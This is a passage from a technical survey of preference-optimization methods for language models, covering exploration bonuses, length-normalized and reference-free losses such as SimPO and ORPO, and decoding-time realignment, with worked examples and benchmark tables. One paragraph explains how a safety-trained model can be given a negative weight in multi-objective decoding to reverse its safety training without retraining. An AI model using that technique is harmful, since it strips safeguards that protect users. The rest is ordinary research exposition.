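minimize over r:  L_RM(r) − (α/β) · ( β log Z − E_ref[r(y)] )

The bracket is the best policy's gain over an average reference response, after subtracting the KL penalty, if r were the true reward. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, the bonus selects one for which this gain is large. Substituting r = r̂ + β log Z turns the bracket into −E_ref[r̂], which gives the XPO loss. Liu and colleagues' pessimistic penalty has the same form, but with the opposite sign and with the imitated responses in place of the reference responses.

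### The reward at a fixed weight

The bonus is a reward-stage term, so the trained policy is the KL-regularized optimum of a deliberately biased reward. These are the minimizers in the three-response example:

| Weight α | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Implicit reward of a minus b | Implicit reward of b minus c | Promised gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
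| 0.01 | 0.576 | 0.284 | 0.141 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.255 | 0.116 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 0.1, a–c pair ten times as frequent | 0.656 | 0.210 | 0.135 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.744 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

These figures assume unlimited labels, so more data won't remove the inflation while α stays fixed. At α = 0.2, the lead of a over c grows from 1.39 to 2.31. The result also depends on the mix of pairs, as it does for other reward-stage terms.

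Above α = 4/15 the loss has no minimum, because moving all the probability to response a lowers the bonus term faster than it raises the preference loss. With one-sided labels the loss has no minimum at any positive weight, because it keeps falling as the log probability of a response that lost its only comparison is pushed down. The theory behind XPO avoids this by assuming that log(π/π_ref) stays within fixed bounds. Xie and colleagues clipped this log ratio at ±500 inside the bonus in their experiments.

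### Why overestimation can help

The guarantee rests on an identity for how far a policy falls short of the optimum π* on the KL-regularized objective J. With r̂ and r̂* as the implicit rewards of π and π*,

J(π*) − J(π) = { E_ref[r̂] − E_ref[r̂*] } + { E_π[r̂ − r] − E_ref[r̂ − r] }

The first pair of braces contains the true gain available over the reference minus the gain predicted by the implicit reward. It is negative when the implicit reward overstates the available gain. The second contains the reward error, which is how much more the implicit reward overrates the policy's responses than the reference's. At α = 0.1 in the table, the two parts are −0.075 and 0.082, so the policy falls short of the optimum by only 0.007.

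An inflated reward can therefore do little harm if the reward error is small. In online training, this error shrinks because the policy generates the overrated responses and receives labels on them. An underestimated reward is not corrected this way, because the policy avoids the response and so never receives a label on it.

Xie and colleagues turn this into a bound. After T rounds, the best policy so far falls short of the optimum by at most about

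(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C/T)

up to logarithmic factors. Here R is the range of the true reward, and V bounds the size of the implicit reward. C is the coverability coefficient: the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. That distribution doesn't have to be the reference, so the bound can hold even if the reference almost never writes the best response. In the two-response example C is at most 2. For an unrestricted class C equals the number of possible responses, which makes the bound useless for text unless the model's structure ties responses together. The theorem also requires that the model can represent the optimum.

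The weight α has to be proportional to β/√(T·C), so a run with a hundred times as many rounds uses a tenth of the weight. In the table, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers a's lead over c from 1.69 to 1.41, close to the true 1.39. A longer run therefore has less bias, but the bias doesn't fade during the run, because the theoretical algorithm keeps α constant and both parts of the loss grow with each new pair.

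### A bonus that changes sign

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, cover both online and offline training with one formula. Their method, VPO, adds the following to the summed preference loss:

sign · αβ · E_cal[log π(y)]

The term's sign is +1 in online training, where it encourages exploration, and −1 in offline training, where it makes the policy pessimistic. The expectation is taken over a fixed calibration distribution that the developer chooses. The online version has the same form as the XPO bonus if that distribution is the reference policy, and the offline version is the ordinary supervised loss if the distribution consists of the dataset's preferred responses.

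VPO requires the average reward under the calibration distribution to be zero. Like the baseline in Liu and colleagues' objective, this requirement fixes the additive constant in the reward, which preference data do not determine.

VPO's schedule also differs from XPO's. VPO sums its preference loss over all labels so far but adds the bonus only once, so the bonus's weight per label falls as 1/t by round t. SELM's preference loss is defined as an average, which doesn't grow with the number of labels, although Zhang and colleagues argue that this loss eventually dominates as feedback accumulates. In their theorem, α is instead proportional to 1/√T.

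### Experiments with the three methods

Each group trained chat models for three rounds and compared the result with iterative DPO. The final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Starting model | DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 27.33% | 29.35% |
| SELM | Zephyr 7B, supervised | 22.19% | 24.25% |
| SELM | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 33.17% | 34.67% |
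| VPO | Zephyr 7B, supervised | 22.19% | 22.15% |

XPO also raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 24.9% to 27.2% and reached 76.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for DPO. Xie and colleagues caution that chat win rates can differ by three or four points between random seeds, so both chat gains could be noise. They also note that XPO performs comparably to a published model trained on four times as many responses, but their DPO baseline beats that model on Arena-Hard too.

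Cen and colleagues took their DPO figures from the SELM paper. VPO led DPO after one round (22.53% against 20.53%) but had lost the lead by the third. In a separate online test on Reddit summaries, VPO beat online DPO head to head. Its margin was larger at α = 0.1 than at 0.01, although its win rate fluctuated more during training. In the offline test on ARC-Challenge, DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

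Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, ran all three methods in one setup. A reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model:

| Method | Win rate, Mistral 7B | Win rate, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Best of three new bonuses | 81.0% | 75.0% |

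Each older bonus beat DPO on one model and did worse than DPO on the other. The new bonuses did better, though reporting the best of three somewhat overstates their advantage. The evidence is stronger on mathematics problems that the reference model, Qwen2.5 7B, had failed to solve in two attempts. After training on these problems, the DPO model solved 56.9% of test problems within 16 attempts, and models trained with the new bonuses solved 61.9–62.8%. Exploration should matter most on problems like these, and there may be little to discover on ordinary chat prompts.

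### Corrections to the theory

Li and colleagues also prove that the bonus in its simplest form does nothing. If a developer rewards a high β log Z with no baseline and then writes the reward as β log(π/π_ref), the bonus becomes the log of a sum of probabilities, which is log 1, or zero, so the loss reduces to plain DPO. This is a fair criticism of how some papers describe the idea, but it doesn't affect the XPO loss, whose log-probability term comes entirely from the baseline. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the published methods work in practice because of adaptations like this baseline. They also point out that VPO's implementation uses rejected responses for calibration, although nothing ensures that their average reward is zero.

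A more serious limitation is computational. XPO's guarantee applies to the exact minimizer of its loss, but Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, note that the bonus makes the loss non-convex even for simple softmax policies, and that there is no known polynomial-time way to minimize it. They also prove that when the reference model rarely produces good responses, any method in their framework must in the worst case draw a very large number of samples from the model. A bonus can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can't remove this sampling requirement. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also notes that there may be computational barriers to implementing such bonuses faithfully.

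Training can miss the minimum of the loss. For example, suppose people prefer a to b two times in three and nobody has compared c with either. If π/π_ref can't fall below some small limit, a slight bonus makes the loss lowest when nearly all the probability is on c. But gradient training from the uniform reference lowers c's probability. With one free parameter per response, the bonus pushes each parameter in proportion to π(y) − π_ref(y), so it amplifies changes that have already happened. The labels comparing a and b lower c's probability slightly at the start, and the bonus then keeps lowering it. Networks with shared parameters may behave differently, but the exact minimizer's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

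An exploration bonus is not always needed. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference, as XPO does, but fit the preferences without any optimism. The total shortfall over T rounds still grows only as log T. This is because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps the probabilities under every candidate optimal policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of those under the reference, so reference samples eventually cover the optimum. Their bound for general preferences contains the same factor, which is about 3 × 10^43 at β = 0.01. This agrees with the two-response example, where DPO fails only when β is small. With a larger β, a developer can leave the bonus out and keep plain DPO's implicit reward.

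The bounds for the bonuses contain large factors too. VPO's bound includes e^(C/β), where C here limits the size of the reward parameters. XPO's bound does not grow exponentially in 1/β but, like Liu and colleagues' bound, grows as e^(2R). *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) replaces the bonus on rewards with one on preferences to remove this dependence. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes earlier bonuses for assuming fresh samples from the policy, when in practice online training mostly reuses old comparisons with limited coverage. Its bonus is larger where those comparisons are sparse, so the bias depends on the whole history of the dataset.

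### Reading a checkpoint

Xie and colleagues set α to 0.00001 in the first round of their language-model runs, 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third. The last round therefore minimized the plain DPO loss, on data that earlier policies had helped to collect. The bonus affects the implicit reward of a checkpoint from either of the first two rounds, and an auditor who doesn't know the schedule can't tell whether a given checkpoint is affected. As with the supervised loss, undoing the bias is impractical for a language model, but the weight gives a rough idea of how serious it is. At β = 0.1, DPO's initial gradient on each response's log-probability has size 0.05, which is 5,000 times the first-round weight. The bonus matches DPO's gradient only on pairs whose implicit rewards already differ by about 9.

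SELM also replaces the reference with the newest model after every round. Even without a bonus, three perfectly fitted rounds in the three-response example would give probabilities of 0.877, 0.110 and 0.014. The implicit reward differences would then be three times their true size when measured against the original reference, but correct when measured against the second-round model.

Zhang and colleagues report that after one round SELM gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the chosen and the rejected responses in held-out data, and take this as a sign of optimism. However, the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which the bonus pushes further below zero. The higher rewards on the held-out responses show that SELM made those responses more likely than DPO did. They don't measure how strongly either model prefers the chosen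 response to the rejected one.

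## Length normalization and reference-free scores

DPO with an exploration bonus still compares two values of β log(π/π_ref). Several popular methods change this score by dividing it by the response length, dropping the reference policy, or both, and they often add a margin or a supervised loss.

### Dividing the score by length

Length-normalized DPO is a response to long answers. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which describes the Tülu 2 models, reports that DPO training raised the average output length of the 13-billion-parameter model from 1,034 to 1,414. The normalized loss compares

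s(y) = (β/|y|) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

which also divides each response's gradient by its length, so long responses no longer dominate an update.

The score is still one number for each response, so the targets add up around every triangle and reward fit holds. At the population minimizer s(y) = r(y) + k, where k is the same for all responses to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(|y| · (r(y) + k)/β)

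This policy is the KL-regularized optimum of |y| · (r + k) rather than r, so policy optimality fails. The formula has no Z because k is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example, with t = e^k, this condition is 16t² + 3t = 3, which gives t = 0.349 and k = −1.05. The probabilities of a, b and c are then about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12, compared with 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 under plain DPO. Length normalization is meant to restrain long answers, but here it makes the longest response, a, more likely.

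The constant k causes this. In plain DPO, rescaling removes any constant added to the rewards. Here length multiplies both the reward and k, so k subtracts 1.05 for each unit of length. The value of k depends on every available response. If c's reward rose from 0 to ln 8, the odds of a over b would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, even though the rewards and lengths of a and b stayed the same. With plain DPO those odds are always 2. In general, greater length further raises the probability of a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference, and further lowers the probability of one that training has made less likely.

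In a length-normalized loss, the normalizer Z cancels only between responses of equal length. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) states that it cancels just as it does in DPO. But at the true KL-regularized optimum, the normalized score is (r − β log Z)/|y|, and the β log Z/|y| term differs between a and b. Their normalized scores are therefore 0.42 apart instead of 0.69, so the loss keeps pushing a upward.

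Still, the policy isn't meaningless. It is the exact optimum of the true reward r under a different penalty:

β Σ (1/|y|) · [π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − π(y) + π_ref(y)]

This penalty is zero when the policy equals the reference and positive otherwise, and it penalizes changes in the probability of long responses less. Length-normalized DPO therefore belongs to the third of the five outcomes, another divergence. An auditor who knows about the normalization can divide each implicit reward by the response's length and recover the true reward differences.

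The β of a length-normalized model is easy to mistake for the β of plain DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists β = 5 for its length-normalized DPO and labels it the KL penalty coefficient. If every response had L tokens, the loss would be plain DPO with β/L in place of β, so 5 corresponds to 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and to 0.01 for responses of 500. When lengths differ, the effective β varies by response.

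*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) suggests that length normalization is equivalent to subtracting a length penalty with a suitable α for each prompt. This is true in the three-response example, with α = −0.33 (a bonus for length), but only because b and c are each one unit long. If both were two units long, normalization would double the gap between their implicit rewards, and no length penalty can change the gap between responses of equal length.

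### Dropping the reference

Removing π_ref from the plain DPO score, so that the loss compares values of β log π(y), is the same as assuming a uniform reference, because equal reference probabilities cancel in every comparison. The loss is still equivalent to RLHF, but with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the policy's entropy.

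The optimal policy for that objective would produce almost nothing but random strings, which few people would want from a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 texts of 100 tokens. Even if 1,000 tokens were plausible at every step, only one text in 10^200 would be sensible. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 10 multiplies a text's probability by about 10^43, which is far too little to make up the difference. Real models don't produce random strings because training starts from an already trained model and stops early, and the data contain no comparisons between random strings.

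The choice also affects how the reward should be computed from the trained model. Suppose the starting model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The reference-free loss still produces probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The usual implicit reward, computed against the starting model, gives a a lead of 2.30 over c, but the true difference is 1.39. Computing the reward as β log π, without the starting model, gives the correct difference.

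### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, combine a reference-free score, length normalization and a constant margin:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ )

*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* substitutes a score based on a response's average log probability into the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper doesn't derive this score from a reinforcement learning objective, and it lists a more rigorous theory as future work. Its reasons for using the score are practical. Training without a reference model took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. The paper also argues that the average log probability resembles the quantity that guides text generation, whereas DPO's score doesn't. After DPO training, the preferred response had a higher average log probability than the rejected one in only about half of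 the training pairs.

That last observation isn't a fault under the RLHF objective, where the change from the reference encodes the reward. The argument about generation is also weaker than it sounds, because Meng and colleagues sampled their AlpacaEval answers one token at a time, which doesn't involve average log probabilities. Beam search does often use them to rank the candidate texts it keeps.

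With length normalization, dropping the reference is instead equivalent to assuming one that picks every token, including the one that ends the text, uniformly at random. That reference's log probability divided by length is the same for every text, so it cancels. In the example, SimPO without a margin gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17. Response a is less likely than under plain DPO because log probabilities are never positive, so the longer of two equally good responses always gets the lower probability. Reward fit still holds, and an auditor can recover r by dividing each log probability by length.

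The margin also removes reward fit, for the same reason as in DPO. Zhao and colleagues try to interpret the margin as a hidden reference policy whose average log probability is higher for every winner than for its loser by the same amount. Such a policy exists if each prompt has one pair, but not if a prompt has pairs in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, because the first two pairs would put a ahead of c by twice the required amount.

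### Contrastive preference optimization

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for training translation models without the extra memory and time that a reference model requires. The loss is DPO without the reference model, plus a supervised loss on the preferred response, and it has no length normalization. The method is abbreviated CPO, as is constrained preference optimization, a different method.

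"Contrastive Preference Optimization" defends its uniform reference with a theorem. Let π_w be an ideal policy that matches the distribution of preferred translations. The theorem states that the reference-free loss, which training minimizes, is an upper bound on the DPO loss with π_w as the reference, plus a constant. The proof sets π_w(y_w) = 1 for every winner, which forces the loser's probability to zero and makes the constant infinite. The DPO loss then reduces to −β[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)], which gives every pair equal weight, like Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted baseline.

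The inequality can be repaired by assuming only that the ideal policy gives each winner at least as much probability as the loser. But a bound on a loss can have a different minimizer from the loss itself. In the three-response example, DPO gives the responses probabilities of about 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06 when the reference is the winners' distribution, and 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when the reference is uniform.

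Xu and colleagues derive the supervised term from a constraint that the policy stay close to π_w, but they set the constraint's multiplier to 1 instead of solving for it. The derivation of regularized preference optimization is sounder because it works for any reference. Under that derivation, contrastive preference optimization is a pessimistic reward fit with a uniform reference. Its policy is the KL-regularized optimum of its own score relative to that reference, but reward fit fails because the supervised term biases the reward.

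### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, begin from supervised training and add a mild penalty for the rejected response. Let P(y) be the response's length-averaged probability, π(y)^(1/|y|). The loss is

−log P(y_w) − λ log σ( log[P(y_w)/(1 − P(y_w))] − log[P(y_l)/(1 − P(y_l))] )

The second part compares odds, P/(1 − P), instead of probabilities. The two would be practically identical if P were the probability of a whole response, which is tiny. They differ here because P is an average per token and can easily be one half.

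Hong and colleagues derive the gradient of this loss and show that it is larger when the model favors the rejected response. They argue that using odds instead of probabilities makes training more stable. In a simulation with random probabilities, log odds ratios were more spread out than log probability ratios scaled by β, so a given gap should require less suppression of the rejected text. Neither the gradient derivation nor the stability argument starts from a KL-regularized objective. The method also doesn't aim to preserve a starting policy, since it can train a pretrained model directly in one stage.

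Both conditions fail. The supervised part biases the fit, and the log odds of P aren't the log ratio of the policy to any fixed reference. With λ = 0.2, close to the values in the paper, ORPO makes b the most likely response in the example, although people prefer a. Most of this comes from the supervised loss, which rewards the two-unit response only half as much for each win. The table collects the minimizers for β = 1, equally frequent pairs and a supervised weight of 1 where one applies:

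| Loss | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Usual implicit reward, a minus b | Usual implicit reward, b minus c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.651 | 0.233 | 0.116 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| SimPO without margin | 0.480 | 0.347 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 0.653 | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 0.518 | 0.319 | 0.163 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
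| ORPO, λ = 0.2 | 0.327 | 0.432 | 0.241 | −0.28 | 0.58 |

### Which changes help in practice

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and also removed SimPO's ingredients one at a time. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two starting points, a Mistral 7B model with supervised training on public data and the stronger Mistral 7B Instruct:

| Method | Mistral 7B, supervised | Mistral 7B Instruct |
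|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 9.8% | 23.8% |

Length normalization is SimPO's most important component, and without it the first model wrote long, repetitive answers. On that model, adding only length normalization to DPO brings it almost level with SimPO, so removing the reference model seems to have contributed little. On the Instruct model, normalization makes DPO worse. Meng and colleagues point out that preferred answers were noticeably longer than rejected ones only in the first model's data.

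SimPO's lead over DPO varies considerably between studies. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, retrained SimPO on the two Mistral models and got 17.7% and 29.7%, which would cut its lead over the published DPO results by about half. They also find that SimPO does not sufficiently explain why it removes the reference model. To supply a reason, they borrow the upper bound from contrastive preference optimization, but that bound applies to total log probabilities, and they switch to averages right after using it.

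Zhao and colleagues tested the ingredients on Llama 3 8B Instruct by adding each to DPO. They averaged the change in four AlpacaEval win rates, raw and length-controlled, under two judges:

| Ingredient | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Mixing a margin into the reference | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Scaling each pair by its uncertainty | +0.16 | +0.35 |
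| Constant margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Supervised loss | not reported | −2.26 |

Length normalization helped most and shortened the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942. RainbowPO, which combines the first three ingredients, reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, compared with 48.4% for a tuned SimPO and 43.7% for a tuned DPO. Removing length normalization from RainbowPO lowered its win rate to 45.7%. These results come from one model and one benchmark, and the standard error of a raw win rate was about 1.5 points, so only the larger effects deserve much weight.

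Tülu 3 compared methods by their average score on a broad set of benchmarks, starting from an early supervised model that scored 55.7. DPO scored 55.2, SimPO scored 51.8 and 52.9 in two settings, and length-normalized DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3. Tülu 3 then tuned length-normalized DPO further and used it for the final 8B and 70B models. Length-normalized DPO had six attempts and plain DPO only one, so the comparison is uneven. Training for three epochs instead of one, at the same β and learning rate, lowered the score from 57.3 to 53.4, a larger drop than the gap between the best run and plain DPO.

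Contrastive preference optimization did clearly better than DPO on translation. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 sentence pairs, updating only 0.1% of its parameters. On translations out of English, the average score from XCOMET, a model that rates translation quality, rose from 92.8 to 94.1, while DPO lowered it to 92.3. XCOMET was one of the two models used to label the training pairs, so some gain on it was likely. The score from COMET-22, which was not used for labeling, also rose, from 87.0 to 87.7. BLEU, an older measure of word overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.9 to 27.0.

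ORPO's results depend on the comparison. In its own paper, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with ORPO beat its DPO counterpart 70.9% of the time on Anthropic's dialogue data, according to a reward model. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, won 41.7% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' one-epoch comparison, ORPO did not change the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which stayed at 22.9%.

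### Good answers without the equivalence

A developer who wants only a good chat model can fairly reply that none of these benchmarks requires the policy to be the optimum of any stated reward. People judge a chat model by its answers, and SimPO's are often better than DPO's. Google's Gemma 2 9B reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% after SimPO training, compared with 67.8% after DPO, and kept its scores on mathematics and general knowledge. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, it rose from 36th place to 25th and led all models under 10 billion parameters in September 2024. The developer's reply also fits Hu and colleagues' view that a loss should be judged by how it behaves in training.

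The KL penalty also had a practical job, though, and something else has to do it once the reference is gone. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models for keeping SimPO's policies near their starting points, and they warn that the loss could in principle fall while the answers degenerate. Their runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct show how much depends on the learning rate:

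| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Grade-school mathematics | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Gemma showed no such trade-off, so a learning rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. A supervised term can also limit how far the policy moves. Adding one to SimPO on the Llama model raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

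In more recent work on replacements, Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the combined length-normalized probability of the winner and loser near its value under the reference. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. They also found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the fall in the winners' probability, and that the penalty acts mainly on those tokens. The penalty is a reward-stage term and would penalize the correct policy in the three-response example, because that policy raises the combined probability of a and b from 2/3 to 6/7.

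In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) address SimPO's sensitivity to β and γ. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on pairs with small reward gaps, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%, but the same change had little effect on pairs with large gaps. Their method compares the two average log probabilities as a ratio and trains the model to reach the same target for every pair. They choose this target from the gaps the model shows before training. This makes the margin easier to set, but the target reflects the starting model and the dataset rather than how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

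## Predicting the policy at other settings

Developers usually choose β by training a separate model at each of several values and comparing the results, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Because of the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, the policies at all other values of β can be calculated from one trained policy without further training, provided that policy is the KL-regularized optimum of a reward that doesn't depend on β.

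### From one β to another

Suppose π is the optimum at β, so that π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Replacing β with β/λ, for some positive number λ, changes this to π_ref · exp(λr/β). Nobody needs to know the reward to compute the result, because exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref up to a constant:

π_new(y) = π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y))^λ / Z

The formula multiplies the policy's log ratio to the reference by λ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference, and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. Values above 1 correspond to a smaller β than the one used in training.

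In the three-response example, going from β = 1 to β = 2 means setting λ = 1/2. With a uniform reference, we take the square roots of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives 0.453, 0.320 and 0.227. Retraining with DPO at β = 2 gives exactly the same policy.

For a language model, Z is again a sum over every possible text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid the sum by applying the formula to one token at a time. Their method, DeRa, runs both models at every step and takes their logits, the numbers that a softmax converts into next-token probabilities. It then samples the next token from

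softmax[λ · h + (1 − λ) · h_ref]

where h and h_ref are the logits of the trained model and the reference.

DeRa is only an approximation, because it ignores how the exact probability of a first token depends on how good its continuations are at the new β. Suppose a and b begin with the same token and c begins with a different one. At β = 2, DeRa gives them probabilities of 0.455, 0.321 and 0.224, which are close to the exact values. At β = 1/2, it gives 0.758, 0.189 and 0.053, while the exact values are 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048. These errors are small, but they can build up over the hundreds of tokens in a real response.

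### Realigned and retrained models

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models they retrained at each β. In the simplest test, a small summarization model earned a reward only for summaries within a fixed range of lengths. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards at every λ and produced similar length distributions.

A harder test used Reddit posts and a learned reward. Liu and colleagues trained one model at β = 0.1 and used DeRa to predict its behavior at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model judged 1,000 summaries. DeRa's results indicated that a smaller β would do better, and retraining confirmed it. The win rates of DeRa and the retrained models agreed well even for λ above 1. However, the two differed more as λ grew in how often they gave the preferred summary the higher average log probability.

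The most useful result came from Zephyr 7B, which its developers had trained with DPO at β = 0.1. DeRa suggested that doubling β would barely affect its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Liu and colleagues also expected a larger β to preserve more of the starting model's ability in mathematics. They retrained the model at β = 0.2, and both expectations held:

| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | GSM8K |
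|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | not reported | 36.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% |

DeRa needs about twice the memory and decoding time of a single model, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the reweighted distribution.

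In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, and reweighting two Gaussians gives another Gaussian, so each step has an exact formula. The researchers trained SDXL, a large image model, at six values of β and predicted each resulting model's average scores from the others. When the target β was larger than the one used in training, the average error was below 0.5% on all three automated measures.

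That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores hardly depend on β. For one preference score, predictions from the model trained at β = 2,000 were off by an average of 0.49% at the five other values of β. Simply repeating the score at β = 2,000 would have been off by 0.43%. The result at β = 500 is more informative, because the retrained model's score dropped noticeably there, from 0.231 to 0.227. The reweighted model's score also dropped, but it fell too far, to 0.224.

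All these experiments compare average scores, and two quite different policies can have the same average. The experiments show that reweighting is good enough for choosing β, but they don't test the predicted probability of any particular response.

### Combining models trained on different objectives

A similar calculation combines models that developers trained on separate rewards. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are the optima for r₁ and r₂, with the same reference and the same β. The optimum for the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, with weights that add up to 1, is

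π(y) = π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ / Z

The reference appears in both models with exponents that add up to 1, so the formula doesn't need a separate term for it. DeRa is the special case in which the second model is the reference itself, which is optimal for a reward of zero.

Here r₁ is the true reward from the three-response example, and r₂ is the brevity bonus from the discussion of MODPO. The optimal policy for r₁ alone gives the three responses probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the optimal policy for r₂ alone gives them 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. With equal weights, the formula gives 0.293, 0.414 and 0.293, which is the policy that MODPO reaches by training on the combined objective.

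Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend this to other divergences in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. For a penalty with function f, they average f′(πᵢ/π_ref) and invert f′ to obtain the combined policy. This requires f′ to be undefined at zero, the same condition as for f-DPO.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the need for the condition with an extreme case with no penalty. Suppose the first objective gives four responses rewards of 1, −1, 0 and 1/2, and the second gives them −1, 1, 0 and 1/2. The first optimal model always gives the first response, and the second always gives the second. With equal weights, the fourth response is best because its average reward is 1/2 and the others average zero. If the third and fourth responses swapped rewards, both models would stay the same, but the third response would be best. No method that uses only the models can distinguish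 these cases. Shi and colleagues prove that for every penalty that fails the condition, any such method performs arbitrarily badly on some set of rewards.

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) searches for a high-scoring response token by token instead of sampling from the combined policy. In theory it should do as well as retraining on the weighted reward, but in experiments it did better on summarization, worse when balancing harmlessness against humor, and slightly worse than MODPO on a safety task. MOD could beat retrained models probably because those models are imperfect. It also usually beat the simpler method of averaging the models' parameters, with a 12.8% higher overall reward when three objectives had equal weight.

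The weights can be negative. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for safety, giving the safety model a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Anyone who can run a safety-trained model alongside a suitable second model can therefore reverse its safety training without further training, because the log ratio between the two models measures what the safety training rewarded.

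Shi and colleagues prove that the combined policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error in any response's log probability. This bound is weak for long texts because token errors add up. The formula also doesn't account for all of MOD's successes. Combining a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models raised the coding score from 41.7% to 45.1%, even though the models lacked the common reference that the derivation requires.

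### When reweighting gives the wrong policy

The realignment experiments used models trained with reinforcement learning or plain DPO. An added loss term can make the reweighted policy differ from the retrained one, even with unlimited data. This table starts from each loss's minimizer at β = 1 in the three-response example and compares the two ways of getting to β = 2, with everything else unchanged:

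| Loss | Reweighted from β = 1 | Retrained at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.453, 0.320, 0.227 | the same |
| Length penalty, α = ln 2 | 0.369, 0.369, 0.261 | the same |
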